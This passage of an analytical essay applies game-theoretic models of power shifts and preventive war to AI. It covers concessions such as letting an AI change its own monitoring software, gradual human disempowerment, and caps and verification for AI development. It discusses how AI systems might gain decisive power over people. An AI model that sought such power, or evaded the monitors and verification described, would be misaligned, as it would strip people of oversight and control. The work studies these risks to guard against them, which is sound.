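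Powell's more reassuring conclusion holds if power grows more slowly than governments discount the future. A rise in *p* from 0.30 to 0.31 is growth of about 3 percent. If a government discounts by 5 percent a period, the rising side's discounted war payoff shrinks with each further period, so looking beyond the next period adds nothing to the danger. If it discounts by 1 percent, the discounted payoff keeps growing, and the end of the rise matters more than the next step.

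The disagreement is therefore about how patient governments are and how long they expect a rise to last, both of which are hard to measure. A leader who expects to lose office within five years may care little about the balance of power thirty years from now, while a general staff that plans for the next generation may care a lot.

### Evidence from one-year shifts

Many statistical studies have looked for a link between power shifts and conflict. They usually measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines each state's share of world totals for population, industry and armed forces.

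*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course text, gives a simple example of such a test. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that could plausibly fight, because they are close together or at least one is a major power. The chapter tests whether a shift in power from one year to the next makes a dispute more likely to begin in the first year. Disputes include threats and displays of force as well as wars. Larger shifts went with more disputes, and the relationship was statistically significant, but the effect was negligible in practice.

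The shifts were small. The proportional change in the ratio between the two states' capabilities averaged 0.08 a year, with a median of 0.05. These figures overstate the change in *p*. If one of two equal states grows until the ratio has changed by 0.08, its share of their combined capabilities rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. If *p* follows that share, it changes by 0.02 or less in a typical year. A shift of that size would make war certain between patient sides only if the war would destroy less than about 2 percent of the total.

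A much larger study, Fogg's (2009) MIT student thesis *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, found a clearer effect of speed. It used more than 571,000 observations covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. Fogg scored each pair on how much the two states mattered to each other, based on their power and the distance between them. Oman and Venezuela would score close to zero, and France and Germany very high.

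Fogg recognised that faster shifts could make war either more or less likely. A fast shift gives the declining state little time to act, but a slow one keeps the two sides evenly matched for longer, which might give them more occasions to fight. In the data, war was more likely when power shifted faster. Fogg also found that the state seeking to change the existing order usually did not provoke the war, which fits the idea that declining states sometimes attack first.

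This result calls for caution. With so many observations, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The capability index also counts soldiers and military spending, so a state preparing to fight will appear to be rising quickly. In that case, the approaching war explains the power shift, not the other way round.

Both of these tests use shifts that happened, whereas the theory concerns shifts that leaders expected. For example, a declining state may attack because it fears another state's rise, and if the war prevents that rise, it never appears in the data. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson therefore developed a statistical model to measure expectations. Larger expected shifts predicted conflict, but they accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in it.

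These weak results count against the idea that power shifts explain most wars. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a shift is very large, because the model predicts a threshold. If war would destroy a tenth of the total, a jump of 0.02 should be no more dangerous than one of 0.01, since both are far below the threshold of 0.11. A study that averages over thousands of ordinary years will find a weak effect even if the few shifts above the threshold always lead to war. Tests of one-year shifts are also poorly suited to Krainin's argument, which depends on the total shift that the declining side expects over many years.

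### Evidence from longer shifts

Research on longer shifts grew out of power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. In this theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the dominant one. Kim and Morrow questioned this in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), arguing that if everyone can see a state rising, its rivals should grant its demands as its power grows, so grievances should not build up. A predictable shift should affect those demands in the same way whether the rising state reaches 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's capabilities.

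In their model, a declining state that gives way receives in each later period what it could expect from a war begun in that period. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, works through a version of the model in which time runs from −1 to 1 and the two states are equal at 0. For a risk-neutral declining state, the loss from giving way is proportional to the speed of its decline and to the square of the time remaining. The state resists as long as this loss is greater than the cost of war. With a war cost of 0.05, raising the speed of decline from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the last moment at which it would resist from −0.10 to 0.13. Because the time remaining is squared, the length of the remaining decline matters more than its speed, which supports Krainin's point.

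Kim and Morrow found that speed has the opposite effect on the rising state. Over typical values in their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is growing slowly, because it gains less by waiting. War breaks out only if both states are willing to fight, so faster growth may not make it more likely overall. In their statistical analysis of past shifts, growth rates explained little about which ones led to war. They also found it necessary to count the support a state could expect from its allies along with its own capabilities.

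A declining state in the model cannot simply attack a rival that would rather make concessions, which is a weakness because such attacks are the central case of preventive war. The results for attitudes to risk are also fragile. In the lecture notes, a more cautious declining state usually gives way earlier under one reasonable formula for those attitudes and later under another.

Kim and Morrow also argued that power transitions cannot cause major wars, since no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, big wars begin as smaller ones that other powers join, as when Austria declared war on Serbia in 1914 and Germany attacked Poland in 1939. The *d* in the tests must therefore be the destruction that leaders expect before the war, which may be far less than what follows. But the claim that power transitions cannot cause major wars does not hold in the bargaining model.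 If a patient declining side expects a total shift of 0.5, war is certain even if both sides correctly expect it to destroy 30 percent of the total.

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) criticised statistical studies for including many periods without a power shift and for cutting long shifts into arbitrary pieces. Lee instead examined twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. In each, the weaker state's economic output changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger state's over roughly a decade, and the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in the region.

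Ten of the twelve shifts ended in war. The declining state started six of these wars and the rising state four. The two peaceful cases were Britain's decline relative to the United States before 1914 and Russia's decline relative to Germany between 1870 and 1890. Reaching equality did not make war more likely. War broke out in four of the six cases in which the rising state caught up with or overtook its rival, and in all six other cases.

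Lee explained the outcomes by the declining state's military strategy. A manoeuvre strategy means trying to paralyse the enemy by getting behind its lines, as Germany did in France in 1940. An attrition strategy means wearing the enemy down through repeated frontal battles. Declining states with a manoeuvre strategy started a war in all five cases. Lee expected those with an attrition strategy to stay at peace, but they did so in only two of seven cases.

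Lee's theory correctly predicted seven of the twelve outcomes, including who would start the war. The best of three rival theories, which emphasised the declining state's military superiority, predicted four, and power transition theory predicted two. Lee estimated that random guessing would have got about three right. In a later book, Lee extended the argument to fourteen power shifts over two centuries.

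The high proportion of wars is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that large shifts are dangerous. Every case involved a large shift, so there is no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed the same. In all ten cases of war, the period that Lee examined ends in the year the war began. Eight of the ten cases belong to the two world wars, so they are not independent tests.

Looking at pairs of states separately can also hide the reason for a war. Lee's table lists Germany in 1914 as a rising state that attacked France and Britain, although a rising state should prefer to wait. The same table shows Germany declining relative to Russia, so fear of Russia could have contributed to Germany's attack on the other two.

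Lee's explanation suggests how a modest economic shift might matter in the bargaining model. If one of two equal economies grows by 20 percent relative to the other, its share of their combined output rises from 0.50 to only about 0.55. If *p* followed that share, patient sides would be certain to fight only if war destroyed less than about 4 percent of the total. A declining state with a manoeuvre strategy, however, may expect a quick victory with few losses, so *d* is low. It may also expect to lose that opportunity once its rival has enough forces to cover the weak points in its defences. Its chance of winning could then fall much further than its share of output. Such a plan also depends on secrecy, so the rising state may underestimate the threat and offer too little to prevent the war.

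## Testing concessions that make the other side stronger

Power can also shift because of an agreement. When Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, they gave up territory that would help Germany in a later war. A side that grants one such demand may soon face another, which it is less able to refuse. This may give it a reason to fight at the start, as a declining side may do when its rival is going to grow stronger anyway. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) showed that conceding can still be the better choice, provided that each small concession has only a small effect on the odds of winning a war.

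### Giving way in small steps

In Fearon's model, two sides divide a territory that yields benefits worth 1 in every period. The rising side holds a share *x*, which determines its chance of winning a war, *p*(*x*). In each period the rising side announces a new division, for example by moving troops into a strip of land, and the declining side either accepts it or goes to war to reverse it. If the declining side fights, the old odds apply, because the rising side has not had time to use its new land militarily. If it accepts, the new division sets the odds for the next period. As in Powell's models, war eliminates the loser, but here it costs each side a fixed amount *c* once, not a lasting fraction *d*.

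The rising side does best by demanding as much as it can without causing a war. If it holds *x* and demands *x*′, the largest demand that the declining side will accept satisfies

(1 − *p*(*x*))/(1 − δ) − *c* = (1 − *x*′) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*′))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The left-hand amount is what the declining side can expect from fighting now. The right-hand amount is that side's share of this period's benefits, plus the discounted value of fighting next period at worse odds. Next period the declining side will face another demand rather than fight, but the demand will leave it exactly as well off as fighting would, so the value is the same.

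A larger demand reduces the right-hand amount. If *p* changes continuously with territory, this amount falls without sudden drops, so some demand makes the two amounts equal unless the declining side is already weak enough to give up everything. The rising side would rather make this demand than fight, because it keeps everything the war would have cost both sides. War therefore never occurs, even though neither side can promise anything about the future. The result also requires that the sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like and that neither is risk-seeking.

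The simplest case is *p*(*x*) = *x*, in which a side with 60 percent of the territory has a 60 percent chance of winning. The equation then reduces to *x*′ = *x* + *c*(1 − δ)². If *c* = 1, so that each side loses the value of one period's benefits from the whole territory by fighting, and δ = 0.9, each step transfers 1 percent of the territory.

Suppose each side starts with half. The declining side expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a war. If it concedes 0.01, it keeps 0.49 this period and expects 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9 from a war next period, which is worth 3.51 today. The total is again 4, so it concedes. If the rising side had demanded 0.02, the total would have been 3.9 and the declining side would have fought.

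At this rate the declining side loses everything in about 50 periods without a battle. This may happen about ten periods sooner, because once its share falls to a tenth, the declining side would lose as much by fighting a war as it could expect to win, so it has no reason to resist a demand for the rest.

The declining side does not regard this path as a disaster, because the worst losses come late and count for little after discounting. The path to elimination is worth 4 to it, the same as it would get if territory had no effect on the odds. In that case, the rising side could demand 0.1 immediately and nothing more after that, and the declining side would keep 0.4 for ever. Whoever leads the declining side in the fortieth period would value the two outcomes very differently.

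More patient sides move more slowly. With δ = 0.99 and the same *c*, each step is 0.0001, and losing half the territory at that rate would take 5,000 periods. Negotiating more often makes little difference to the overall speed. If the period in the first example is a year and the sides negotiate monthly instead, each step shrinks to about 0.0009, or 0.011 a year.

Real states do not always give way. Fearon pointed out that in 1939 Finland fought the Soviet Union and Poland fought Germany, although both could expect to lose. Such states may hope that another power will intervene, or their leaders may have their own reasons to fight. The model leaves out both possibilities, so it probably understates how often a weak side resists.

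### Where the concessions end

Concessions stop if the two sides reach a division at which the declining side would fight rather than give up any more. Whether such a division exists depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. Scholars of international relations call it defence dominance when a little extra territory changes those odds only slightly, and offence dominance when it changes them a lot.

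The table shows results for three versions of the example, again with *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9. In each version, equal shares of the territory give equal odds. The side that makes the offers starts with either half of the territory or 0.35 of it.

| Effect on the odds of an extra 0.10 of territory | Final share after starting at 0.35 | Final share after starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (defence dominance) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
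| 0.10 (*p*(*x*) = *x*) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 (offence dominance) | 0.1 | 1 |

Under defence dominance, the starting point does not matter. Each concession reduces the conceding side's chance of winning by less than it reduces its share, so that side becomes more willing to fight for what is left. When it holds 0.3, it still has a 40 percent chance of winning. A war would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, the same as keeping 0.3 for ever, so the demands stop. Baliga and Sjöström noted that a transfer can also make the receiver less aggressive, since it has more to lose in a war and less left to win.

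Under offence dominance, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. A side that makes the offers and starts with half takes everything in about 25 periods. If it starts with 35%, it has to give way even though it makes the offers, and it ends up with 10%. By then it has no chance of winning a war, but it keeps that 10% because the other side would lose as much by fighting for it as it would gain.

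These results mostly hold for other ways of bargaining. Fearon considered any procedure in which both sides can choose war in every period and territory keeps moving in one direction. In the defence-dominant example, the offering side's final share would lie between 0.3 and 0.7, whoever makes the offers. In the offence-dominant example, a side that starts with more than 0.6 would eventually take nearly everything.

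The case *p*(*x*) = *x* is less robust. Neither side would rather fight than keep what it has, so the declining side loses everything only because the rising side can act first and make it choose between accepting the new terms and fighting. Fearon conjectured that the existing division would last if both sides had to agree to every change. Control over who can change the terms may therefore protect a weak side better than its remaining strength does.

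### A mountain pass

Fearon's peaceful result fails if a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. Suppose the rising side holds 0.4 of the territory, up to the foot of a mountain pass, and has a 55 percent chance of winning a war. With *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, it expects 4.5 from fighting and only 4 from keeping its share, so it will fight unless it gets more. But any further concession would include the pass and raise its chance of winning to 75 percent.

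The declining side can expect 3.5 from a war now. If it gives up the pass, it gets at most 0.6 this period, and a war next period would be worth 1.5, or 1.35 today. The total of 1.95 is less than 3.5, so it fights. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, but the declining side could not rely on the rising side to accept that split after gaining the pass. Fearon gave the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel, as an example of territory that might have this effect.

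In Fearon's version, a jump of any size is enough if the sides are sufficiently patient and the side making demands would rather fight than keep its present share. Powell traced this partly to treating war as a one-off loss, which very patient sides can ignore. If war instead causes a lasting loss of a fraction *d*, the size needed depends on which side has the bargaining power.

If two very patient sides have even odds and *d* = 0.1, each can secure 0.45 of the benefits by force. The rising side currently holds less than that and demands a pass that would raise its chance of winning to 0.55. If it also sets the terms afterwards, it will leave the declining side only what that side could get by fighting, which is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. This is less than 0.45, so the declining side fights now. It would also fight if the pass raised the rising side's chance of winning by much less.

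If the conceding side sets the terms, it need give the rising side only 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 and can keep 0.505, so it would rather hand over the pass than fight. War is certain only if the jump exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), or 0.11, the usual threshold for patient sides. If the two sides shared the bargaining surplus equally, the threshold would be half that, about 0.056.

This correction matters because small jumps are common, as rivers and ridges cross many disputed territories. Powell thought some discontinuity more realistic than perfect continuity, but a jump of *d*/(1 − *d*) seemed less plausible. So the danger from ordinary geography depends heavily on whether the side making demands can also dictate the terms.

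An indivisible concession has a similar effect. In the example with steps of 0.01, suppose land changes hands only in blocks of 0.02. The declining side would fight rather than give up a block, but the rising side would rather keep its half than fight, so no land changes hands. The blocks protect the declining side here, and they lead to war only if the rising side is dissatisfied enough to fight for one.

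### Concessions and growth over time

The continuity in Fearon's model concerns the effect of a concession. If giving up a tenth of the territory would be too dangerous, the sides can agree on a hundredth or a thousandth. They cannot choose a smaller step when power grows with time, because the growth happens whatever they agree. Fearon's result therefore does not show that power can shift peacefully whenever it shifts smoothly.

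In the earlier example, *p* rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in 30 steps of 0.01, with *d* = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, and war was certain. Suppose instead that the same shift comes from ceded territory, with *p*(*x*) = *x* and the rising side making the offers. If the rising side demands as much as the declining side will accept, each step multiplies the declining side's share by (1 − *d*)/(1 − δ*d*), or about 0.999. The first step raises *p* by less than 0.0008, and the whole shift takes about 500 periods. The declining side can limit the pace of this shift by threatening to fight, which it could not do in the earlier example, although both paths are smooth.

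The effect of patience also depends on whether one side's power rises through concessions or with time. If it rises through concessions, more patient sides make smaller ones, which keeps the peace. If it rises with time, patience doesn't change the size of each step, and by Krainin's result it makes war more likely.

Smooth AI progress therefore does not satisfy Fearon's condition. The sudden increases in AI capability that worried Goldstein would come with time, and even if growth were gradual, the declining side could not slow it by refusing a demand. Capability might also grow smoothly while a single decision, such as putting an AI system in charge of a country's air defences, changes the odds of winning a war at once.

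### What people might concede to AI systems

People could strengthen AI systems by giving them computing power, permission to act without review, or control of institutions. Computing power most resembles the land in Fearon's model because people can hand it over in almost any amount. Permissions are harder to divide. For example, an AI system either can or cannot change the software that monitors it, and granting that one permission could shift a lot of power at once, as surrendering a mountain pass could.

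Institutions may have similar thresholds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that governments depend on police and soldiers who can refuse orders, and that people can threaten revolt as a last resort. Automating the security forces would weaken both restraints. A government might automate them one task at a time without knowing which task, once automated, will leave the forces unable to refuse.

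Fearon's model assumes that both sides know how each concession affects the odds of winning a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice until people have already ceded their authority, and calls for research to find the tipping points. If one side does not recognise that a concession will shift the odds against it, it may avoid a war by conceding something it would otherwise have refused to give up.

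Influence can shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as its user stops questioning the advice, and the advice itself affects how quickly this happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, yet miss the influence the system gains over months of use.

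People may also be unable to choose the pace even when they can see what they are giving up. Kulveit and colleagues argued that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that do not, and that governments face similar pressure from rival states. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. A law firm that refuses to delegate work to AI may lose its clients to one that does. Humanity as a whole could stop making concessions, but each firm faces a shift that will continue whatever it does, so concessions that nobody can coordinate behave much like growth over time.

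### A peaceful path that ends badly

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human work. About 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, which gives workers money to spend and governments a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did the work instead, those incentives would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them.

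Kulveit and colleagues described how losses in one area could lead to losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making further replacement easier. If the state supported the displaced workers, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. This resembles offence dominance, in which each concession makes the next harder to refuse, but Kulveit and colleagues did not estimate how strong the effect is.

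In Fearon's model, the declining side gives way to avoid a war, and its willingness to fight limits each step. But in gradual disempowerment, people give way because each step is useful to whoever takes it. No threat is necessary, and nothing like the indifference equation limits the pace.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, disputes how far this would go. It argues that people would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income even if nobody earned a wage, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. Unless the AI systems were misaligned, the likely result would be a few very powerful people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The reply estimates that everyone being disempowered in a world that had solved the technical problem of alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe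 caused by misalignment. That figure is a guess, but the objection is good. Still, people who own nothing would lose their bargaining power whether a few people held power or everyone lost it.

The reply is also right that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, but that time helps only if people use it to change the terms while they still have something to bargain with. In Fearon's simplest case, the declining side sees the whole path from the beginning. Its war payoff still falls from 4 to zero over 40 periods, and it never gains a new reason to resist.

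In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubted that people would give way so quietly, and criticised gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the opposition it would provoke. People who expect to lose their influence may organise to prevent this, and the resulting conflict could begin well before AI systems become powerful enough to justify the fear. This fits the logic of preventive war, but Jedlička offered historical cases only as illustrations, so they do not show how likely effective resistance is.

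A deal that both sides willingly accept can still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) explained that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people facing powerful AI systems, that could be less than they had before AI existed.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before. An AI system with no concern for people will give them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their help. If it would lose 30 percent, both can gain from cooperation. If it would lose only 10 percent, every deal it would accept leaves people worse off than before. But if people could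 also destroy 15 percent of what it might produce, their combined leverage of 25 percent would exceed the fifth they need.

Mohseni accepted that an AI system might get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, who would then lose nothing when it stopped needing them. The model also assumes that AI systems will depend less on people as the systems improve, but new kinds of human work could delay this.

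The harm from a concession depends partly on whether people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people keep the means to change the rules and take back authority, from permanent disempowerment, in which they may keep their formal powers but have no realistic way to use them. For example, a right to withdraw computing power is of little use if hospitals and power stations can no longer run without it. Mohseni therefore recommended tracking both what AI systems can do and how much they still depend on people, and setting up ways to bind these systems to future terms while people can still halt the transition. People would have to negotiate any later arrangement from a weaker position.

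## Finding out whether a power shift can be seen, deterred or negotiated

The tests for growth over time take the power shift as given. But a government can often choose how strong to become, and may choose to be less strong than it could be. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising side that fears a preventive war does not offer to give up part of its future strength. Chadefaux showed that if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power as well as territory, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be.

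### Giving up future strength

In the earlier example with a jump from 0.3 to 0.6, the rising side would have kept 7.4 under a peaceful deal, compared with an expected 5.4 from war, but nobody could rely on it to honour the deal. If it can cancel part of the jump, for example by scrapping warships under construction, cutting the jump to 0.10 makes a peaceful deal possible. If it will be able to dictate the terms afterwards, it has to cut the jump further, to about 0.02. In either case, giving up strength leaves it better off than fighting, because it keeps everything the war would have destroyed and can still end up with as much as 7.4.

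Chadefaux's own model has two rounds of bargaining. In each round, one side proposes how to divide a territory and a stock of military resources, and the other accepts or fights. The division of resources in the first round sets the odds of winning in the second. Those odds change smoothly from certain defeat for a side with no resources to certain victory for a side with all of them, so some division always produces the odds that a deal requires. The declining side does not have to trust a promise, because its rival will lack the strength to demand better terms. Chadefaux's earlier dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), reports that the result also holds when growth rates are uncertain and under any bargaining procedure in which war is an option.

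Governments have made bargains of this kind. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a stronger economy and had announced that it would build a fleet "second to none". In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, these two countries, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 dealt with an underlying source of power by putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and impose fines. Germany's economy remained free to grow. The authority could not have stopped a determined government by force, but it could have given early warning.

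Chadefaux argued that such bargains are more common than the record suggests, because states often hold back from arming when they expect a rival to object. This is plausible but hard to test, since a build-up that never happened leaves little evidence of why it didn't. A concession of strength also keeps the peace only while the side that made it cannot easily rebuild. The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

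### When strength cannot change hands

Some sources of power, such as training, morale and knowledge, are impossible to give away. Chadefaux thought this a smaller problem than it seems, because these sources win wars mainly in combination with material ones. In one possible formula, power depends on *M*^α × *I*^(1−α), where *M* is material capabilities, *I* is immaterial ones, and α is the weight of the material ones. If the two have equal weight, a side whose knowledge becomes four times as good can offset the gain by giving up three quarters of its equipment.

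A state cannot acquire some other capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, in small steps. If it starts building the weapon, its rival may attack to stop it. If it gives up the weapon, it may itself have to fear the rival's later demands.

Reassuring neighbours is also harder when the same asset provides both benefits and power. A country can scrap its tanks without becoming poorer, but if its strength comes from its economy, it would have to give up income to reassure them. Chadefaux suggested that China might refuse to slow its growth for that purpose. Fearon had shown that sides can bargain peacefully over objects that affect power, but he assumed that both are equally patient, and Chadefaux found that this assumption affects the result.

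Suppose two sides bargain over a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. They have even odds of winning a war now, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Even if the declining side holds 0.7 of the territory in the first period, its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent in the second. If both sides value the two periods equally, they can agree on that division, because the rising side will soon recover what it has conceded. But if the rising side cares only about the present, it will fight rather than accept less than 0.4 now. The declining side could then keep at most 0.6, which would reduce its later chance of winning to, say, 10 percent. It could expect 0.8 in total from peace and 0.9 from war, so it fights.

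The most dangerous pair is therefore a patient declining side and an impatient rising one. Chadefaux guessed this might describe a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy, but acknowledged that nobody can observe discount factors directly.

A third party can also make a concession too damaging to offer. For example, a rising side might have a declining rival to its east and another rival to its west. If it appeases the eastern rival by giving up strength, the western rival will have a 70 percent chance of beating it. If it fights in the east, it has an 80 percent chance of winning and gaining territory, which would reduce the western rival's chance to 20 percent. It also has a 20 percent chance of losing, which would raise the western rival's chance to 80 percent. On average, fighting reduces that chance from 70 to 32 percent. If the dispute in the west is over a territory worth 1,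 a patient rising side will fight in the east as long as that war destroys less than 0.38 in value for the two sides combined. The model leaves out alliances, which might change the result in either direction.

Domestic politics can also prevent an agreement. Many in the Japanese army and on the right regarded Prime Minister Hamaguchi's signing of a further naval agreement as treason, and in 1930 a gunman tried to kill him. A rival may also doubt that the next leader will honour a schedule of reductions that the current one has accepted.

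### Visible and hidden arming

Chadefaux assumed that each side knows what the other has. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied what happens when a side may not know. In their model, power shifts because one side decides to arm, for example by starting a nuclear weapons programme. Arming is expensive and takes time to change the odds of winning a war, and the other side can attack in the meantime.

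In this illustrative example, arming would raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 and reduce the rising side's payoff by 0.10. War would destroy a tenth of the total. Both sides are very patient, and if they stay at peace they share the bargaining surplus equally. The table gives their payoffs as fractions of the total, with the rising side's first.

| | Declining side attacks | Declining side stays at peace |
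|---|---|---|
| Rising side arms | 0.17 and 0.63 | 0.49 and 0.41 |
| Rising side does not arm | 0.27 and 0.63 | 0.32 and 0.68 |

If the declining side can see its rival arming, it will attack, because it gets 0.63 from attacking and 0.41 from not attacking. Arming would therefore leave the rising side with 0.17 instead of 0.32, so it does not arm, and the declining side has no reason to fight. The threat of preventive war alone prevents the shift.

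If the declining side cannot see what its rival is doing, this no longer works. If it never attacked, its rival would have a reason to arm, but if it always attacked, the rival would not pay to arm and the war would be a waste. Each side therefore has to act unpredictably. In this example, the rising side arms 19 percent of the time and the declining side attacks 63 percent of the time. Because the declining side attacks without knowing whether its rival is arming, in 81 percent of its wars the rival was not arming.

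Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming, because an attacker that expects an easy victory needs less evidence of arming before it attacks. In the example, the proportion would rise from 81 to 91 percent if war destroyed a twentieth of the total instead of a tenth.

Imperfect detection can keep the peace. If the declining side has at least a 53 percent chance of detecting the rising side's arming in time, and attacks only when it does, the rising side doesn't gain by arming. This assumes there are no false alarms. If there can be false alarms and nobody is arming, every alarm is false, so the declining side would do better to ignore them, and the rising side could then arm.

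Visibility also fails to deter shifts too small to be worth a war. If *p* rose by only 0.05, the declining side would get 0.635 from peace, slightly more than the 0.63 it would expect from fighting, so its rival could arm by that amount openly. The declining side would have a reason to resist only if it expected more such steps.

### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders thought that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would greatly change the balance of power, expected to lose little in a war, and could not rule out a hidden programme. In the model, these conditions can lead a state to attack on weak evidence. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

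The case fits the theory only if American leaders believed that inspections could not settle the question. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002, and about two weeks before the invasion they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Waiting for them to finish would have done much less harm than a war. Some American officials also had other reasons for wanting to remove the Iraqi government, so uncertainty about weapons may better explain why the war seemed acceptable than why it happened.

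Iraq's earlier history gave some reason to distrust inspections. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, a large and visible target, to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time and that the attack led it to start one in secret. The attack also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical method. A decade later, although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

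Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubted that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If that is right, Israel removed a smaller threat than it thought. International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes on nuclear programmes can halt them temporarily, but can also drive them underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

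A strike on a visible programme may reduce the power shift for a few years, but the target also learns to hide. Later attempts to deter it then rely on poorer information, which in the model makes war more likely even when the target has stopped arming. War in the model eliminates one side, whereas the 1981 attack was a single raid. An attacker that leaves its rival in place should therefore count the loss of visibility as a drawback of striking.

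### The cost of standing guard

Even when deterrence works, it may be too expensive to continue, and this can lead to war without a power shift. Powell's condition for this compares the damage a war would do with the cost of deterrence and the advantage of attacking.

For very patient sides, at least one prefers to fight if

*d* < *m* + (1 − *d*)*g*.

Here *m* is the share of all resources that the two sides together spend on deterring each other, and *g* is the advantage of taking the offensive, meaning one side's chance of winning when it rearms and attacks minus its chance when the other side does. Suppose war would destroy 0.10 of the total, *m* is 0.06 and *g* is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, which exceeds 0.10, so one side would rather fight, although neither *m* nor *g* would be enough alone. This is also a commitment problem, because both sides would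 gain by cutting their forces together but neither can trust the other to do so.

In a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that situation, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment.

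The letter is good evidence that a leader could reason this way, but it isn't a pure example of the mechanism, because the Soviet nuclear force was still small and growing and so the ordinary motive for preventive war also applied. Eisenhower did not start such a war, and the United States kept paying for deterrence until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

That outcome assumes that the guarding never ends. Expecting the rivalry to end can help keep the peace. If the two sides spend 0.15 of their resources on deterrence each period but expect the rivalry to end after 20 periods, then with δ = 0.99 those periods make up about 18 percent of the total value, and deterrence uses only about 0.03 of the total. A war that would destroy 0.10 would waste more than that, so saving on deterrence is no longer a reason to fight.

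Agreements to limit arms can reduce the cost of guarding, but they do not remove other reasons to fight. Chadefaux noted that Britain and Germany both came to favour restraint in their naval race between 1912 and 1914, largely to save money. They still went to war in 1914.

### Caps, stages and verification for AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, Goldstein proposed limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Another proposal was to better measure the capabilities that would matter in a war. The first two would reduce the power shift, while the third would make it easier to see. The table groups the main options by the quantity they change.

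| Measure | What it changes | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the rate of growth | Δ | Systems improve on new tests faster than the capped measure does |
| Cap at a fixed level | Total shift | Systems keep improving after they have reached the cap |
| Staged increases | Δ, and the total shift if people can refuse a stage | Nobody ever delays or refuses a stage |
| Verification of training | Visibility and guarding cost | Chips or electricity use that no declared training run explains |
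| Verification of unreleased models | Visibility and guarding cost | A new model far exceeds anything its developer had declared |

A cap on the rate of growth, if it works, rules out a sudden jump. Its effect on a long rise depends on how patient the sides are. For example, if the quick climb is slowed to the pace of the long climb, war is no longer certain with δ = 0.99, but it is still certain with δ = 0.999. A cap at a fixed level is more reliable when the sides are patient because it limits the total shift, but developers would have to give up more of what AI could do for them.

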